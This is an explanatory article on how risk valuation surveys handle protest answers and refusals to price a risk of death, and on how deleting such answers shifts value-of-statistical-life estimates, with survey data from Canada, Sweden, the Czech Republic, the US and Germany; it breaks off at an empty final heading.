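# Protest answers and refusals to trade lives against benefits in risk valuation surveys

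## What do risk valuation surveys ask, and what counts as a refusal?

In a risk valuation survey, economists ask members of the public how much money they would give up for a smaller chance of dying, or how much they would want in return for accepting a larger one. Governments use the answers, together with evidence from wages and purchases, to weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it should prevent. Many respondents give a figure, but others write zero in anger, say that no sum would be enough, or leave the question blank. Economists still disagree about how to handle these responses.

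A plain version of the survey question is: "Out of every 10,000 people your age, 30 will die in the next year. A painless treatment would cut your own risk from 30 to 29 in 10,000, for that year only. What is the most you would pay for it?"

Suppose you say $400. If 10,000 people took the treatment and each paid $400, they would pay $4 million between them, and on average one person who would have died that year would live. Economists call the $4 million the value of a statistical life (VSL), and they get it by division:

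VSL = willingness to pay ÷ cut in risk = $400 ÷ (1/10,000) = $4,000,000

Real figures are of the same order of magnitude. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a default of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, derived from 26 estimates published between 1974 and 1991 (EPA 2024). Only five of those estimates come from surveys, and the other 21 are based on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs.

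The VSL is a rate, in the way that a speed is a rate. Someone driving at 60 miles an hour has not promised to drive for an hour, and someone who pays $400 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk has not offered to die for $4 million. Alberini (2005), in *Robustness of VSL Values from Contingent Valuation Surveys*, shows where the rate comes from. Let p be the chance of dying, w a person's income, and U(w) the satisfaction she gets from that income if she lives. If money is worth nothing to her once she is dead, her expected satisfaction is (1 − p)U(w). The amount of income that exactly makes up for a tiny change in risk is then

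VSL = U(w) ÷ [(1 − p)U′(w)]

where U′(w) is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. The top of the fraction is what she loses by dying. The bottom is what a dollar is worth to her, scaled down by the chance that she won't be around to spend it. As p climbs towards certainty the bottom shrinks towards zero and the rate rises without limit. So the $4 million is a fair guide to what she would pay to avoid a risk of 2 in 10,000, and no guide at all to what she would want for a risk of one in two.

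The term "value of a statistical life" is often misunderstood. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of answers for the public, compares the usual misunderstanding to a mugger's demand for your money or your life. EPA has proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, but Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* observes that no replacement has caught on. The misunderstanding can affect refusals, because a respondent who thinks she is being asked what her life is worth may be refusing a question that isn't in the survey.

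### Paying for safety and taking money for danger

The $400 is an example of willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for a loss. For example, if a factory wanted to open near your home and its fumes would raise your risk of dying by 1 in 10,000 a year, your WTA would be the smallest sum for which you would agree. According to Carson et al. (2000), the choice between the two measures should depend on who holds the right to the good. If you already have the right to clean air, the economist should ask for your WTA.

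Income limits what anyone can pay, so even an extreme answer implies a finite dollar value. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life* considers a respondent who would give up all her present and future resources, except what she needs to survive, to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk. It treats her as placing an infinite or at least a very large value on her life. If she has $300,000 to give, dividing that amount by the risk gives a VSL of $3 billion.

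A demand for compensation has no such ceiling, so refusals of the two questions fall at opposite ends of the scale. Someone who wants to resist a WTP question can answer zero, which lowers the average a little, but a single WTA answer that no amount would be enough, among a thousand ordinary ones, makes the average infinite.

Willingness-to-accept (WTA) and willingness-to-pay (WTP) questions also differ morally. Whittington, Adamowicz and Lloyd-Smith (2016), in *Asking Willingness-to-Accept Questions in Stated Preference Surveys*, report that WTA questions typically draw many more protests, blank answers and rejections of the whole scenario. Some people regard payment for accepting a worse environment as a bribe. Others can't recall ever being paid for such a thing, so they don't believe they would get the money. In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric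 Administration advised researchers to use WTP because it was the "conservative choice", meaning that it gave lower values. Whittington and colleagues reasonably call this logic odd, since a lower value is no better if the survey asked the wrong question.

A WTP question can offend for the opposite reason, because it asks people to pay for something they may feel they already own. Whittington and colleagues imagine a town whose government once promised free piped water. Most households have given up waiting and will pay for a connection, but a quarter still regard the water as their right. Someone who feels the same way about her own safety may well answer "nothing", even though she wants the safety very much.

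### The ways of asking

In contingent valuation, economists ask people what they would pay or accept for a described change that has no market price. In the open-ended form, respondents name the amount themselves. Researchers use this form less than they once did, partly because so many people answer with zero or an absurdly high amount, according to Johnston et al. in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (2017).

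With a yes/no question, the respondent doesn't have to come up with an amount herself. Alberini describes a 1996 telephone survey of 2,029 Swedish adults, in which interviewers offered a treatment that would lower the risk of death in the coming year by 2 in 10,000, at a price that varied from person to person between 300 and 10,000 kronor. One reply doesn't reveal a person's exact WTP, but the share of people who say yes at each price lets the analyst estimate the average, here about 6,300 kronor. Dividing by 2 in 10,000 gives a VSL of about 31 million kronor, or about $4.75 million at the time. When a public programme would provide the safety, researchers often present the choice as a referendum, in which the programme goes ahead and the respondent's taxes rise by a stated sum only if a majority votes for it.

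Johnston et al. prefer a single yes/no question for public goods, because a respondent who believes that her vote could count and that she would really have to pay has no reason to misstate her view. But this format makes refusals harder to identify. A "no" at 3,000 kronor might come from someone who would have paid 2,000, someone who thinks the treatment is worthless, or someone who will not buy safety at any price.

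A contingent valuation survey values a good as a whole, while a choice experiment treats it as a bundle of attributes. The methods guide from MARBEFES (2026), a European project on marine ecosystems, uses a beach as its example. For a risk of death, each card might show two safety programmes that differ in deaths prevented, years of delay and cost, along with the option of changing nothing. The respondent picks one option from each of a series of cards. The analyst can then work out how much more people will pay for each further death prevented.

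Health economists also use person trade-offs, which leave money out. Respondents state how many people helped in one way would equal one person helped in another, such as how many cures for deafness would do as much good as saving one life. Hammitt and Tuncel (2015) use a related approach in which respondents choose between options that differ only in health risks, and they suggest that people may find this easier than weighing health against money. Such choices can also help explain a refusal. If a respondent would accept no amount of money for a risk but would exchange it for another risk, she probably objected to putting a price on it.

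### Answers that resist a price

Some of the answers below are refusals and some only look like them. The examples are invented.

| Kind of answer | Example | What it seems to mean |
|---|---|---|
| True zero | "Nothing. The rent takes all I have." | The safety is worth nothing to her, or she cannot afford it |
| Protest zero | "Nothing. Whoever poisoned the river should pay." | She may want the safety, but objects to some part of the question |
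| Infinite bid | "Offer me the whole town and I'd still say no." | No compensation would be enough |
| "Don't know" or no answer | "I couldn't put a number on that." | She is undecided, indifferent, confused or unwilling |
| Rejecting every trade | She ticks "no change" on all eight cards. | Every offer was too poor, or she never compared them |
| Breaking off | She closes the browser when the price appears. | Anybody's guess |

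The true zero is on the list, although it is not a refusal, because nobody can tell it from a protest by the written answer alone. "Nothing" may come from a pensioner with no money to spare, or from a man who thinks one year at those odds isn't worth worrying about. It may also come from a neighbour who is furious at the idea of paying for air that someone else polluted, and who may value the cut in risk more than anyone else in the sample.

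The answer "nothing" is even more ambiguous in response to a willingness-to-accept (WTA) question. When a respondent is asked how much money she would take to live with an extra risk of 1 in 10,000, "nothing" can mean that she would accept the risk without payment, which makes her WTA zero, or that no amount would persuade her, which makes it infinite.

Researchers therefore follow up with a debriefing question about why the respondent answered as she did. This helps, but Rankin and Robinson (2018), in *Accounting for Protest Zeros in Contingent Valuation Studies*, reviewed 38 surveys and found no agreed rule for separating true zeros from protests. For example, most researchers counted "I can't afford it" as a true zero, but one team counted it as a protest.

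Some people also refuse by giving a positive amount. Rankin and Robinson note that protesters in WTA surveys sometimes demand outrageously high sums, and they think it plausible that some people who offer a token sum in a WTP survey are protesting too. A debriefing question asked only of people who bid zero will miss both groups.

People answer "don't know" for several reasons. Johnston et al. list needing more time, having no opinion, being unable to decide, liking both options equally and not understanding the choice. They do not list moral reluctance, but a respondent who says "I couldn't put a number on that" might be expressing it. When researchers remove the "don't know" option, people who would have chosen it tend to answer "no", so some of the "no" answers in a yes/no survey without it may be hidden abstentions. Breaking off is harder to study. Research ethics requires that respondents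 be free to stop at any time, and those who stop at the payment question never reach the debriefing question, where they might have explained why.

### Noise, objection or unwillingness

Refusals might be noise, reflecting confusion or haste rather than a settled view of the risk, and there are good grounds to suspect that some are. Alberini points out that people have little practice with tiny probabilities, and that difficult questions can produce random answers and "nay-saying", the habit of answering no whatever the price. *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* (Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt, 2022) suggests that the cuts in risk offered in surveys may be too small to mean anything to respondents. Better explanation seems to improve the answers people do give. *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* reports a 1999 survey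 of 930 people in Hamilton, Ontario, in which researchers showed the risks as coloured squares on a grid and tested whether respondents understood them before mentioning money. Respondents were then willing to pay more, on average, for larger cuts in risk, as we would expect if they understood the question. If refusals are noise, they should become rarer when surveys take this kind of care, and the same person should answer differently on another day. Analysts who could identify such answers would lose little by excluding them, and *Value of Statistical Life Analysis and Environmental Policy* (Dockins, Maguire and colleagues, 2004) passes on Alberini's advice to use debriefing questions to identify them.

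A refusal might instead be an objection to the question. The respondent understands the risk but distrusts the government, thinks the polluter should pay, or will not take what looks like a bribe. She is sincerely rejecting the terms of the deal, so different terms should change her answer. Whittington and colleagues cite a study in which people preferred public goods to cash as compensation for a nuisance site near their homes. One of those people could truthfully have answered "no amount of money," but an economist would have been wrong to conclude that she would refuse the site on any terms.

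The respondent may also mean what she says. She understands the numbers and doesn't object to who is asking or who pays, but she still won't accept the risk in return for anything on offer. One possible source of such an answer is what psychologists call a protected value, which its holder says must not be traded for other goods, whatever the amounts. This kind of refusal should persist after a clearer explanation, a different form of payment and a second interview. Routine deletion does the most damage here, because the analyst then estimates what risk the public will tolerate from a sample that leaves out the people who reject it.

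## How often do people refuse to price a risk of death?

The damage done by deleting refusals depends on how many people refuse, and mortality surveys give only a rough idea of that number. In the Ontario survey of 1999, between a fifth and a little over a third of respondents would pay nothing for a lower risk of death. When American researchers asked shoppers in the 1980s to accept a slightly more dangerous insecticide in return for a discount, about three-quarters of one group would not buy it at any price. Neither figure is a rate of protest, because the Ontario figure mixes protests with true zeros, and the shoppers were turning down a risk of injury rather than death, in a product most people can do without.

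### Zero bids in Ontario

Krupnick and colleagues ran the Ontario survey on computers at a centre in Hamilton, with people aged 40 to 75. They offered an imaginary product, not covered by health insurance, that would lower the buyer's own risk of dying over the next ten years. One group of 630 people first considered a cut of 5 in 1,000, and another group of 300 first considered a cut of 1 in 1,000. Each respondent saw a yearly price between C$100 and C$1,100, payable for ten years. A "yes" led to a higher price, and a "no" or "not sure" led to a lower one. Anyone who turned down both prices then had to say whether they would pay anything at all.

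Of the respondents, 19.5% would pay nothing for the larger cut in risk and 36.8% would pay nothing for the smaller one. Krupnick and colleagues call these shares large, but not very different from those in earlier surveys about risk.

That last question matters because some people who do not say yes to the first price would pay a smaller sum. Among people whose first price was C$100, the lowest opening price, about 27% did not say yes. An analyst who had only this first answer might have concluded that 27% were unwilling to pay anything.

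The difference between the two groups also limits how many of the zeros could be refusals on principle. Someone who won't buy safety at all should turn down a cut of 5 in 1,000 as firmly as a cut of 1 in 1,000. The groups were similar in age, income and education, so the share of such people should be about the same in both, and it cannot be much above 19.5%, the share of zeros in the group offered the larger cut. The other 17 percentage points in the group offered the smaller cut were probably people who thought the product did too little to be worth buying. Some of the 19.5% must have thought so too, so the true share of principled refusals is likely to be lower still.

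Poverty does not seem to explain the zero bids. Krupnick and colleagues looked for personal characteristics that would predict a zero bid for the larger risk reduction and found only one, a low score for mental health. People who would pay nothing tended to say that they had not considered whether they could afford the product. *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* sensibly suggests that people who don't intend to buy something don't bother to check their budget. That explanation fits protesters and people who find the product useless equally well.

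Confusion about probability also does not appear to explain many of the zero bids. If confused people had produced most of them, removing those people should have raised the average bid. Under their strictest rule, Krupnick and colleagues removed about 17% of the sample: people who said, at least at first, that they would rather be the person with the higher risk of death, people who failed both tests of reading the risks, and people who admitted to a poor grasp of chance. The average bid for the larger risk reduction fell from C$601 a year to C$593, and the average for the smaller one rose from C$368 to C$386. This check is limited because a person can read a grid of coloured squares correctly and still be puzzled by the payment scheme, as 13% of respondents said they were.

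Doubts about the product may better explain the zero bids. When debriefed, 31% of all respondents doubted that it would work, and 17% said they had bid less for that reason. A quarter expected side effects, and a fifth did not believe that the stated risk of death applied to them. Krupnick and colleagues report these answers only for the whole sample, so we cannot tell how many zero bids came from people who disbelieved the offer. Their published debriefing results cover belief and understanding, but do not report how many people thought it wrong to put a price on safety.

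The offer gave people few of the usual reasons to protest, since it involved no new tax, no government programme and no polluter who ought to have paid. Some respondents may have felt that Canada's public health system should provide such a product free, though this is a guess.

The survey also let people answer "not sure." These answers became more common as the price rose, at a rate the researchers could not distinguish statistically from that of the "no" answers. If most of them had come from reluctance to price a life, they should have been about equally common at every price. So most of the people who were unsure were probably hesitating over the price, and the researchers counted them as saying no.

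Nobody quit the survey partway through, but many eligible households did not take part. Of 3,591 eligible households, 1,079 refused because the C$35 payment for taking part was too small. Another 455 declined because of mobility problems, and about 600 people agreed to come but missed their appointments. The response rate was 26%. No one knows whether the people who stayed away would have bid zero more often than those who took part.

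### A "no" without a follow-up

The 1996 Swedish telephone survey described earlier asked each person a single yes/no question about paying for the treatment, with no follow-up. At the lowest price, 300 kronor (about $40), 51% said yes, so nearly half of this group did not agree to pay even that much. We can't tell from the survey how many of them would have refused at any price.

The answers also depended only weakly on price. At 10,000 kronor, more than 30 times the lowest price, 29% still said yes. When Alberini fitted a bell-shaped curve to the answers, it implied that 54% of Swedes placed a negative value on the treatment, meaning they would have to be paid to accept a painless way of staying alive. She reasonably switched to curves that rule out negative values, but the odd result still shows that many people said no at prices where an economist would have expected a yes.

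Alberini then tried to estimate the number of habitual refusers in the Ontario data by statistical means. Suppose that a share α of people say no whatever the price, and that everyone else says yes if the price is below the most they would pay. Let F(B) be the share of these other people whose limit lies below the price B. Then

share saying yes at price B = (1 − α) × [1 − F(B)]

As the price falls towards zero, so does F(B), and the share saying yes rises towards 1 − α. The share who still say no when the price is almost zero is therefore the share who always say no.

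Alberini estimated α at 26% using only the first answer from each person who considered the larger cut. A number like this could arise because only 73% of respondents said yes at C$100, and the model had to extrapolate to lower prices. When she added the answers to the follow-up prices, the estimate dropped to zero. Yet when Krupnick and colleagues had asked the same group directly, almost a fifth had said that they would pay nothing. Alberini's curve can place many people very close to zero, and it may have placed these respondents there.

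A version of the model designed to detect random answers did even worse. It implied that 51% of people had answered the first question at random, and 66% once the follow-ups were included. Alberini rejects both figures as implausible because the same respondents had answered the rest of the survey consistently. She also cites simulations in which such models were reliable only if the analyst had assumed the right shape for the curve and the right kind of odd behaviour, and if that behaviour was not too rare. The direct question about paying "anything at all" is a much better guide to how often people refuse.

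### Respondents who disappear before the count

In some surveys the refusals are hard to find because analysts remove or alter unusual answers before publishing the results. Alberini re-analysed a 1998 Swedish postal survey in which people named their own price for a lower risk of dying on the road. Following the original researchers, she dropped people who left the price blank or named more than 5% of their annual income. She changed each zero to 2 kronor so she could take its logarithm. Her regressions covered 518 of the 935 questionnaires about fatal risk. Many of the people left out had named an ordinary price, but she had to drop them because they gave no estimate of their own risk or a very low one. Readers cannot work out from the results how many people refused to name a price or named a huge one in protest.

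The European Chemicals Agency funded a larger set of surveys in the Czech Republic. The agency's *Determinants of willingness-to-pay for cancer risk avoidance* (2019) covers three online surveys from 2019 and compares them with one from 2014. All four questioned people aged 45 to 60. Each respondent saw seven cards. Each card offered a choice between keeping an existing risk of cancer and paying between 2,200 and 10,000 koruna a year for five years for a lower chance of getting cancer, a higher chance of surviving it, or both.

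The researchers removed more than a quarter of the people who had completed these surveys:

| Survey | Completed | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,145 | 753 | 34% |
| May 2019 | 1,253 | 926 | 26% |
| May–June 2019 | 1,279 | 936 | 27% |
| October 2019 | 1,507 | 1,114 | 26% |

The researchers removed these people because they finished in less than about half the typical time or gave a wrong answer to the first question of a short probability quiz, not because they protested. Most of the removals were for the quiz. In the October survey, for example, 352 people failed it and 73 were too fast. The researchers suspect that those who failed were not paying full attention, which is plausible. But someone who dislikes the exercise may also click through it quickly and carelessly, so the removals probably included a few people who were angry rather than inattentive.

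The people who remained chose the costlier, safer option on 51% of the cards in 2014 and on 58% in May 2019. These are shares of choices, so they don't show that 40 or 50% of Czechs refuse to pay for protection from cancer. Suppose that half of 1,000 respondents accept every card and the other half reject every card. The safer option then gets 50% of the choices, and 500 people have rejected every trade. But the share could also be 50% if all 1,000 people accepted the cheap offers and rejected the expensive ones, with nobody refusing on principle. ECHA doesn't report how many people rejected all seven cards, so either case could be close to the truth.

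ECHA found that willingness to pay rose almost in proportion to the size of the cut in risk, and exactly in proportion in the May 2019 sample. This is reassuring about the sample as a whole, but it is little evidence about firm refusers, because the statistical model allows each person a general leaning towards yes or no. In the model, someone who rejects all seven cards has a very strong leaning towards no, and their answers need not disturb the overall pattern.

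### Accepting more danger for a discount

The highest refusal rate comes from a question about willingness to accept. In *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (1987), Viscusi, Magat and Huber asked shoppers about a $10 can of insecticide. They explained that misuse caused two kinds of injury, with 15 cases of each for every 10,000 cans sold. For households without young children, the injuries were poisoning through the lungs and through the skin. These shoppers were willing to pay an average of $3.78 more per can to remove both risks.

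When the researchers asked what discount would make the shoppers accept one additional case of each injury per 10,000 cans, 77% of the shoppers in this group said they would not buy the riskier insecticide at any price. If removing 15 cases of each is worth $3.78, one case of each is worth about 25 cents, so a discount of about that size might have been expected to be enough.

These answers are much weaker than infinite bids. A discount cannot be larger than the price of the can unless the shop pays people to take it, so a shopper could gain at most $10. Dividing $10 by 1 in 10,000 gives $100,000, so a shopper who refused showed only that she valued preventing one injury of each kind at more than $100,000. That figure is high compared with the $3.78, but somebody who dreads being poisoned might reach it without objecting to trading money for health. Refusing was also easy, because she could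 buy the ordinary can or a fly swatter instead.

The study asked about injuries, which also limits what we can infer from it about death. People might refuse a risk of death more often, because death is so much worse. They might also refuse it less often if the risk came with something they wanted more than insecticide, such as a better job.

### Choosing between people

People also refuse person trade-offs, which involve no money. Suppose a researcher asks how many cures for a bad knee would do as much good as saving ten lives. One respondent says "ten" because she thinks every patient deserves the same treatment, whatever is wrong with them. Another says no number of knee cures could be enough. *Why People Refuse to Make Tradeoffs in Person Tradeoff Elicitations* (Damschroder et al., 2007) treats both answers as refusals, though the "ten" is easy to miss because it looks like an ordinary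 answer.

Questions about other people may encourage this kind of response. In *Trading People versus Trading Time* (2005), Damschroder and colleagues asked 64 members of the public to think aloud as they answered two questions. In a time trade-off, participants said how much of their own life they would give up for better health. In a person trade-off, they compared numbers of patients. When the treatments saved lives, 68% of participants brought up a principle other than producing the greatest benefit during the person trade-off, such as the equal worth of lives or not discriminating against the sick, compared with 5% during the time trade-off.

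People were more likely to answer as members of society when they compared patients, and as individuals when they considered their own time. Answering as members of society would give them more reasons to refuse, but a person can worry about fairness and still name a number, so the 68% is not a refusal rate. It is also imprecise, because Damschroder and colleagues divided their 64 participants among three versions of the interview, which left only about 20 people to compare life-saving treatments.

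### Do some formats draw more refusals?

The shares from the money surveys look like this when we put them side by side:

| Survey | What people considered | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, 1999 | Paying for a cut of 5 in 1,000 in the risk of death over ten years | People who would pay nothing | 19.5% |
| Ontario, 1999 | Paying for a cut of 1 in 1,000 over ten years | People who would pay nothing | 36.8% |
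| Sweden, 1996 | Paying 300 kronor for a cut of 2 in 10,000 over one year | People who did not say yes | 49% |
| Czech Republic, 2014 | Paying for a lower risk of dying from cancer | Choices that kept the existing risk | 49% |
| Czech Republic, May 2019 | The same | Choices that kept the existing risk | 42% |
| United States, 1987 | Taking a discount for a higher risk of two injuries | People who would not buy at any price | 77% |

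The shares range from 19.5% to 77%, but much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The Swedish figure of 49% includes people who would have paid 250 kronor, while the Canadian figure of 19.5% excludes people who would have paid C$20. The Czech figures include people who accepted six cards out of seven. Only the two Ontario figures are properly comparable, and they differ because of the size of the cut in risk, not the format.

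People probably refuse more often when asked how much compensation they would accept for a risk than when asked how much they would pay to avoid it. The insecticide study is evidence for this, as is Whittington and colleagues' finding, mostly from environmental surveys, that questions about willingness to accept attract more protests. It is unclear how much of the gap between 19.5% and 77% is due to compensation, because the two studies also differ in the harm, the product, the country and the size of the risk. A fair test would offer similar people the same change in the same risk of death, and vary only whether they paid to avoid it or received money to accept it.

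There is less evidence on public programmes, and it is slightly surprising. ECHA lists an earlier survey of Czech parents in which the value of a statistical life was about €2.3 million when a public programme reduced the risk of cancer, and about €1.9 million when people reduced it through private action. We might expect the public value to be lower, because people who distrust the government or resent taxes have an extra reason to reject a public programme, and their protest zeros would lower the average. The comparison is only indirect evidence about refusals, however, because a minority could have protested while everyone else offered more for a programme that would also protect their neighbours.

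## How are protest answers identified, and what does removing them change?

Protest answers can lower the average bid only if they stay in the sample, and analysts usually remove them. To identify them, analysts ask respondents who bid zero to explain why, then sort the reasons into protests and true zeros. They delete the protests and average the remaining bids. Both the sorting and the deletion can change the final value considerably.

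### From "nothing" to a code

Halstead, Luloff and Stevens, in *Protest Bidders in Contingent Valuation* (1992), follow a postal survey through the whole procedure. In 1989 the questionnaire went to 1,500 households in New England, and different groups answered about different animals. In the bald eagle version, respondents imagined that budget cuts had ended public protection of the bird and that a private fund would take over. Would they give a stated sum, somewhere between $5 and $150, every year for five years? Anyone who said no then picked one of five replies:

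- The amount was too high, but they would give a smaller sum, which they wrote in.
- The eagle should survive, but the money should come from taxes and licence fees.
- The eagle was worth nothing to them.
- The eagle mattered to them, but they refused to put a dollar value on it.
- They had some other reason, which they explained.

Across all the animals, the survey produced 305 bids, and 207 of them were zero. Halstead and colleagues treated two of the five replies as protests: wanting the money to come from taxes and fees, and refusing to name a value. The 98 people who gave these replies made up a little under half of the zeros and almost a third of the sample. Leaving them out, instead of counting them as zeros, raised the average bid for New England's wildlife by almost half, from $9.80 to $14.46 a year.

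Halstead and colleagues counted 98 protesters, but the true number may have been well above that. Of the people who bid zero, 42% chose "other", and the researchers classed all of them as non-protesters. Someone who wrote that the state had no business cutting the budget would therefore have been grouped with someone who dislikes eagles.

The analyst also can't be sure that people give their real reasons. Johnston et al. warn that because respondents answer the debriefing question after they bid, the bid may influence the reason they give. Halstead and colleagues worry that some people ticked the most palatable reply. "The money should come from taxes" sounds better than "I don't care about eagles." Rankin and Robinson suggest that people on low incomes may prefer to give any other reason than admit they can't pay. In both cases the analyst would delete a true zero as a protest, and the average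 would be too high.

### Which reasons count as a protest?

Rankin and Robinson's review lists the reasons respondents gave to about twenty research teams and how each team coded them. The teams often agree, but for most kinds of protest at least one team coded the reason differently from the others.

| Reason for bidding zero | Usual code | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| "The government should pay" or "polluters should pay" | Protest | None listed |
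| Distrust of the authorities or the scheme | Protest | In a survey about adding folic acid to flour, "I am against universal additives in principle" counted as a true zero |
| Refusal to put a price on the good | Protest | A respondent who could not price something affecting an unborn child counted as a true zero |
| Too little information | Protest | In the folic acid survey, wanting to see further research counted as a true zero |
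| "It is worth nothing to me" | True zero | None listed |
| "Other things matter more" | True zero | None listed |
| "I can't afford it" | True zero | One team counted it as a protest |

The exception about the unborn child is the most worrying for anyone valuing a risk of death. The respondent wrote that you "can't really put a price on something that involves your unborn child." The researchers thought people who answered like this might not have understood the spirit of the questionnaire. They recorded her answer as a true zero, which treats the benefit as worthless to her, even though she plainly cared about the child.

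Researchers also make the opposite mistake, treating sincere answers as protests. In a survey about protecting old forests in the Pacific Northwest from fire, they coded "Fire is natural and benefits forest" as a protest. It looks like a sincere opinion that the programme would do no good, and perhaps some harm. Deleting it removes someone who valued the programme at zero or less.

Some coding rules treat an objection as a failure to understand. *Sensitivity to scale of willingness‐to‐pay within the context of menorrhagia* covers 85 women who were being treated for heavy periods. The researchers removed 4 who gave no value and 11 whose explanations they read as protests. They defined a protest as an explicit objection to being asked to pay for health care, and concluded that anyone who raised one had not understood that the exercise was hypothetical. That doesn't follow, because a woman can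 know she won't be charged and still object to the idea of paying.

A "true zero" can come from someone who values the good. In *Threatened Bird Valuation in Australia*, 353 of 645 respondents would not contribute to a fund for threatened birds. Twenty of them said they supported bird conservation in other ways, and the researchers coded them as true zeros. This coding is reasonable for measuring demand for one more fund, but it makes little sense for measuring how much people value birds.

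Economists disagree about whether a survey measures the value of a good or support for a whole policy. Jorgensen, Syme and colleagues (1999), in *Protest Responses in Contingent Valuation*, describe a view on which the coding rule should depend on whether the analyst treats the survey as a market or as a referendum. In a market, the analyst wants to know the value of the good, and a respondent's dislike of the tax interferes with measuring it. In a referendum, people vote on the whole policy, including who pays for it, so on this view a zero from someone who objects to the tax is a genuine no vote.

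The market view seems more suitable for a value of a statistical life. A government agency applies the same figure to many safety rules, which are funded in different ways, so an objection to one tax shouldn't lower it. A refusal to price safety at all is different because it would apply to every rule. In the New England survey, 63% of the protesters objected to the method of payment and 37% refused to name a value. An analyst who deletes both groups under a single label can no longer tell them apart.

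### Protests that come with a positive bid

Most researchers ask only people who bid zero about their objections. In *Distinguishing protest responses in contingent valuation*, Frey and Pirscher (2019) also asked people who bid positive sums. They surveyed 1,335 people in Germany, mostly through a university mailing list, and left out vegetarians. Respondents said how much extra they would pay for eggs, pork or chicken if farmers treated the animals better, and gave a reason from a list or in their own words.

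Frey and Pirscher then counted the protesters in two ways. They found that 8.7% of the sample bid zero and gave a protest reason, while 32.3% gave a protest reason regardless of their bid. The usual debriefing question would have missed nearly three-quarters of the larger group because they did not bid zero.

The larger figure is generous because Frey and Pirscher counted "the question is too difficult" and "I need more information" as protests. These made up about 15% of the larger group's reasons. But an equal share of the reasons were that animal welfare is a moral question that money cannot regulate, so some people evidently believe this and still name a price.

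In Frey and Pirscher's survey, the whole sample would pay an average of €0.97 extra for six eggs if farmers raised the male chicks instead of killing them. People who gave a protest reason, including those who bid zero, would pay an average of €0.89. Dropping this whole group, about a third of the sample, raised the average only to €1.02. Dropping the unusually high bids instead had a much larger effect, lowering the average to €0.58.

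### How many people protest?

The broadest count is in *Determinants of protest responses in environmental valuation* (Meyerhoff and Liebe, 2010), which covers 254 samples from 157 environmental studies. According to Frey and Pirscher, the average share of protesters in these studies was 18%, and the highest was 59%. Meyerhoff and Liebe found more protesters when the survey asked for payment through entrance fees, but many other features of survey design made no significant difference. They also found that most studies did not adequately report how researchers had identified and handled protesters. The 18% is therefore an average of shares that researchers calculated under different rules, some of which they never published.

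Some higher figures are shares of zero bids rather than of all respondents. Rankin and Robinson cite several studies in which protests made up between 50% and 73% of zero bids. These figures are compatible with an average of 18% of all respondents, because most people in a typical survey bid more than zero. In the New England survey, protesters were 47% of those who bid zero and 32% of the whole sample.

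Who protests varies between studies. Rankin and Robinson cite several in which older people and men were more likely to protest, and others that found no such pattern. In Germany, the respondents who combined a zero bid with a protest reason were younger than the others and more often women. People with low incomes protested more often in Germany and in most of the studies Rankin and Robinson cite, so deleting protesters will often leave a sample richer than the public. Meyerhoff, Mørkbak and Olsen (2014) add in *A Meta-study Investigating the Sources of Protest Behaviour in Stated Preference Surveys* that values from different surveys aren't comparable if protests depend on the kind of respondent or the design of the survey.

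### What deletion does to the value of a statistical life

Suppose economists ask 1,000 people what they would pay to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Six hundred name sums that average $500, 150 give true zeros, 150 give protest zeros, and 100 decline to answer. Protesters then make up half of the zeros and 15% of the sample, which is not far from the usual figures in environmental surveys.

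The 600 positive bids add up to $300,000. What happens next depends on the 250 people who protested or declined:

| Treatment of the 250 | Calculation | Average WTP | VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | $300,000 ÷ 1,000 | $300 | $3.0 million |
| Drop them | $300,000 ÷ 750 | $400 | $4.0 million |
| Give each the average positive bid | $425,000 ÷ 1,000 | $425 | $4.25 million |

How the analyst treats the 250 protest answers can decide whether a government adopts a safety rule. A rule that costs $3.5 million for each death it is expected to prevent passes a cost-benefit test if she drops those answers and fails if she counts them as zeros.

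All three treatments are guesses about the same unknown number. Let m be the average amount that the 250 would really have paid. Then

average WTP = ($300,000 + 250m) ÷ 1,000 = $300 + m/4

and the VSL is 10,000 times as large. Counting refusers as zero sets m at $0, and giving them the average positive bid sets it at $500. Deletion looks like a way to avoid guessing, but for the purpose of estimating what the public would pay, it sets m at $400, the average among everyone who stayed in. If the refusers are people who care intensely about safety and would really have paid $1,500 each, the average is $675 and the VSL is $6.75 million.

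The VSL also depends on how analysts code zero answers. Suppose a stricter analyst decides that 50 of the 150 true zeros were really protests and drops them along with the others. She now divides $300,000 by 700 people, and the VSL rises to about $4.3 million, even though nobody has changed their mind about safety.

The 100 people who declined are even harder to classify. *Multi-country willingness to pay study on road-traffic environmental health effects* separates people who are unwilling to give a value from those who are unable to. Those who are unable might have an ordinary value that a better survey could have drawn out, but those who are unwilling might have no price at all, in which case m isn't a number.

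The economist A. M. Freeman, quoted by Rankin and Robinson, made the case for deletion in 1986. He argued that people who think pricing unethical must be left out of the average bid because their zeros don't indicate their true valuations. He was right about the zeros, but leaving these people out assumes that they would have paid the same on average as everyone else, and we don't know that either.

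The New England survey provides some evidence on this point, because respondents also reported what they had actually given to wildlife causes in the past year. Non-protesters had given an average of $34.00 and protesters $11.61. For that group, the best guess for m would be below the average but well above zero. Protesters who refused to name a value had given $27.58, nearly as much as non-protesters, while those who objected to the method of payment had given only $5.23. These averages come from about 36 and 62 people, so a few generous donors could have changed them a lot. The order also reversed when respondents divided an imaginary gift of $1,000, with those who had refused to name a value giving $24 to wildlife and those who objected to the method of payment giving $43.

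Rankin and Robinson suggest that, before deleting protesters, the analyst compare their age, income and other characteristics with those of the people who made positive bids. If the groups match, she may delete the protesters, and if they differ, she should report the results both with and without them. This is better than deleting protesters without checking, but it can be falsely reassuring. Halstead and colleagues tried to identify protesters from 17 characteristics, including age, income, education and attitudes to wildlife, and correctly identified only 28% of them. The protesters were much like the other respondents on these characteristics but had given about a third as much money.

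### When no sum is enough

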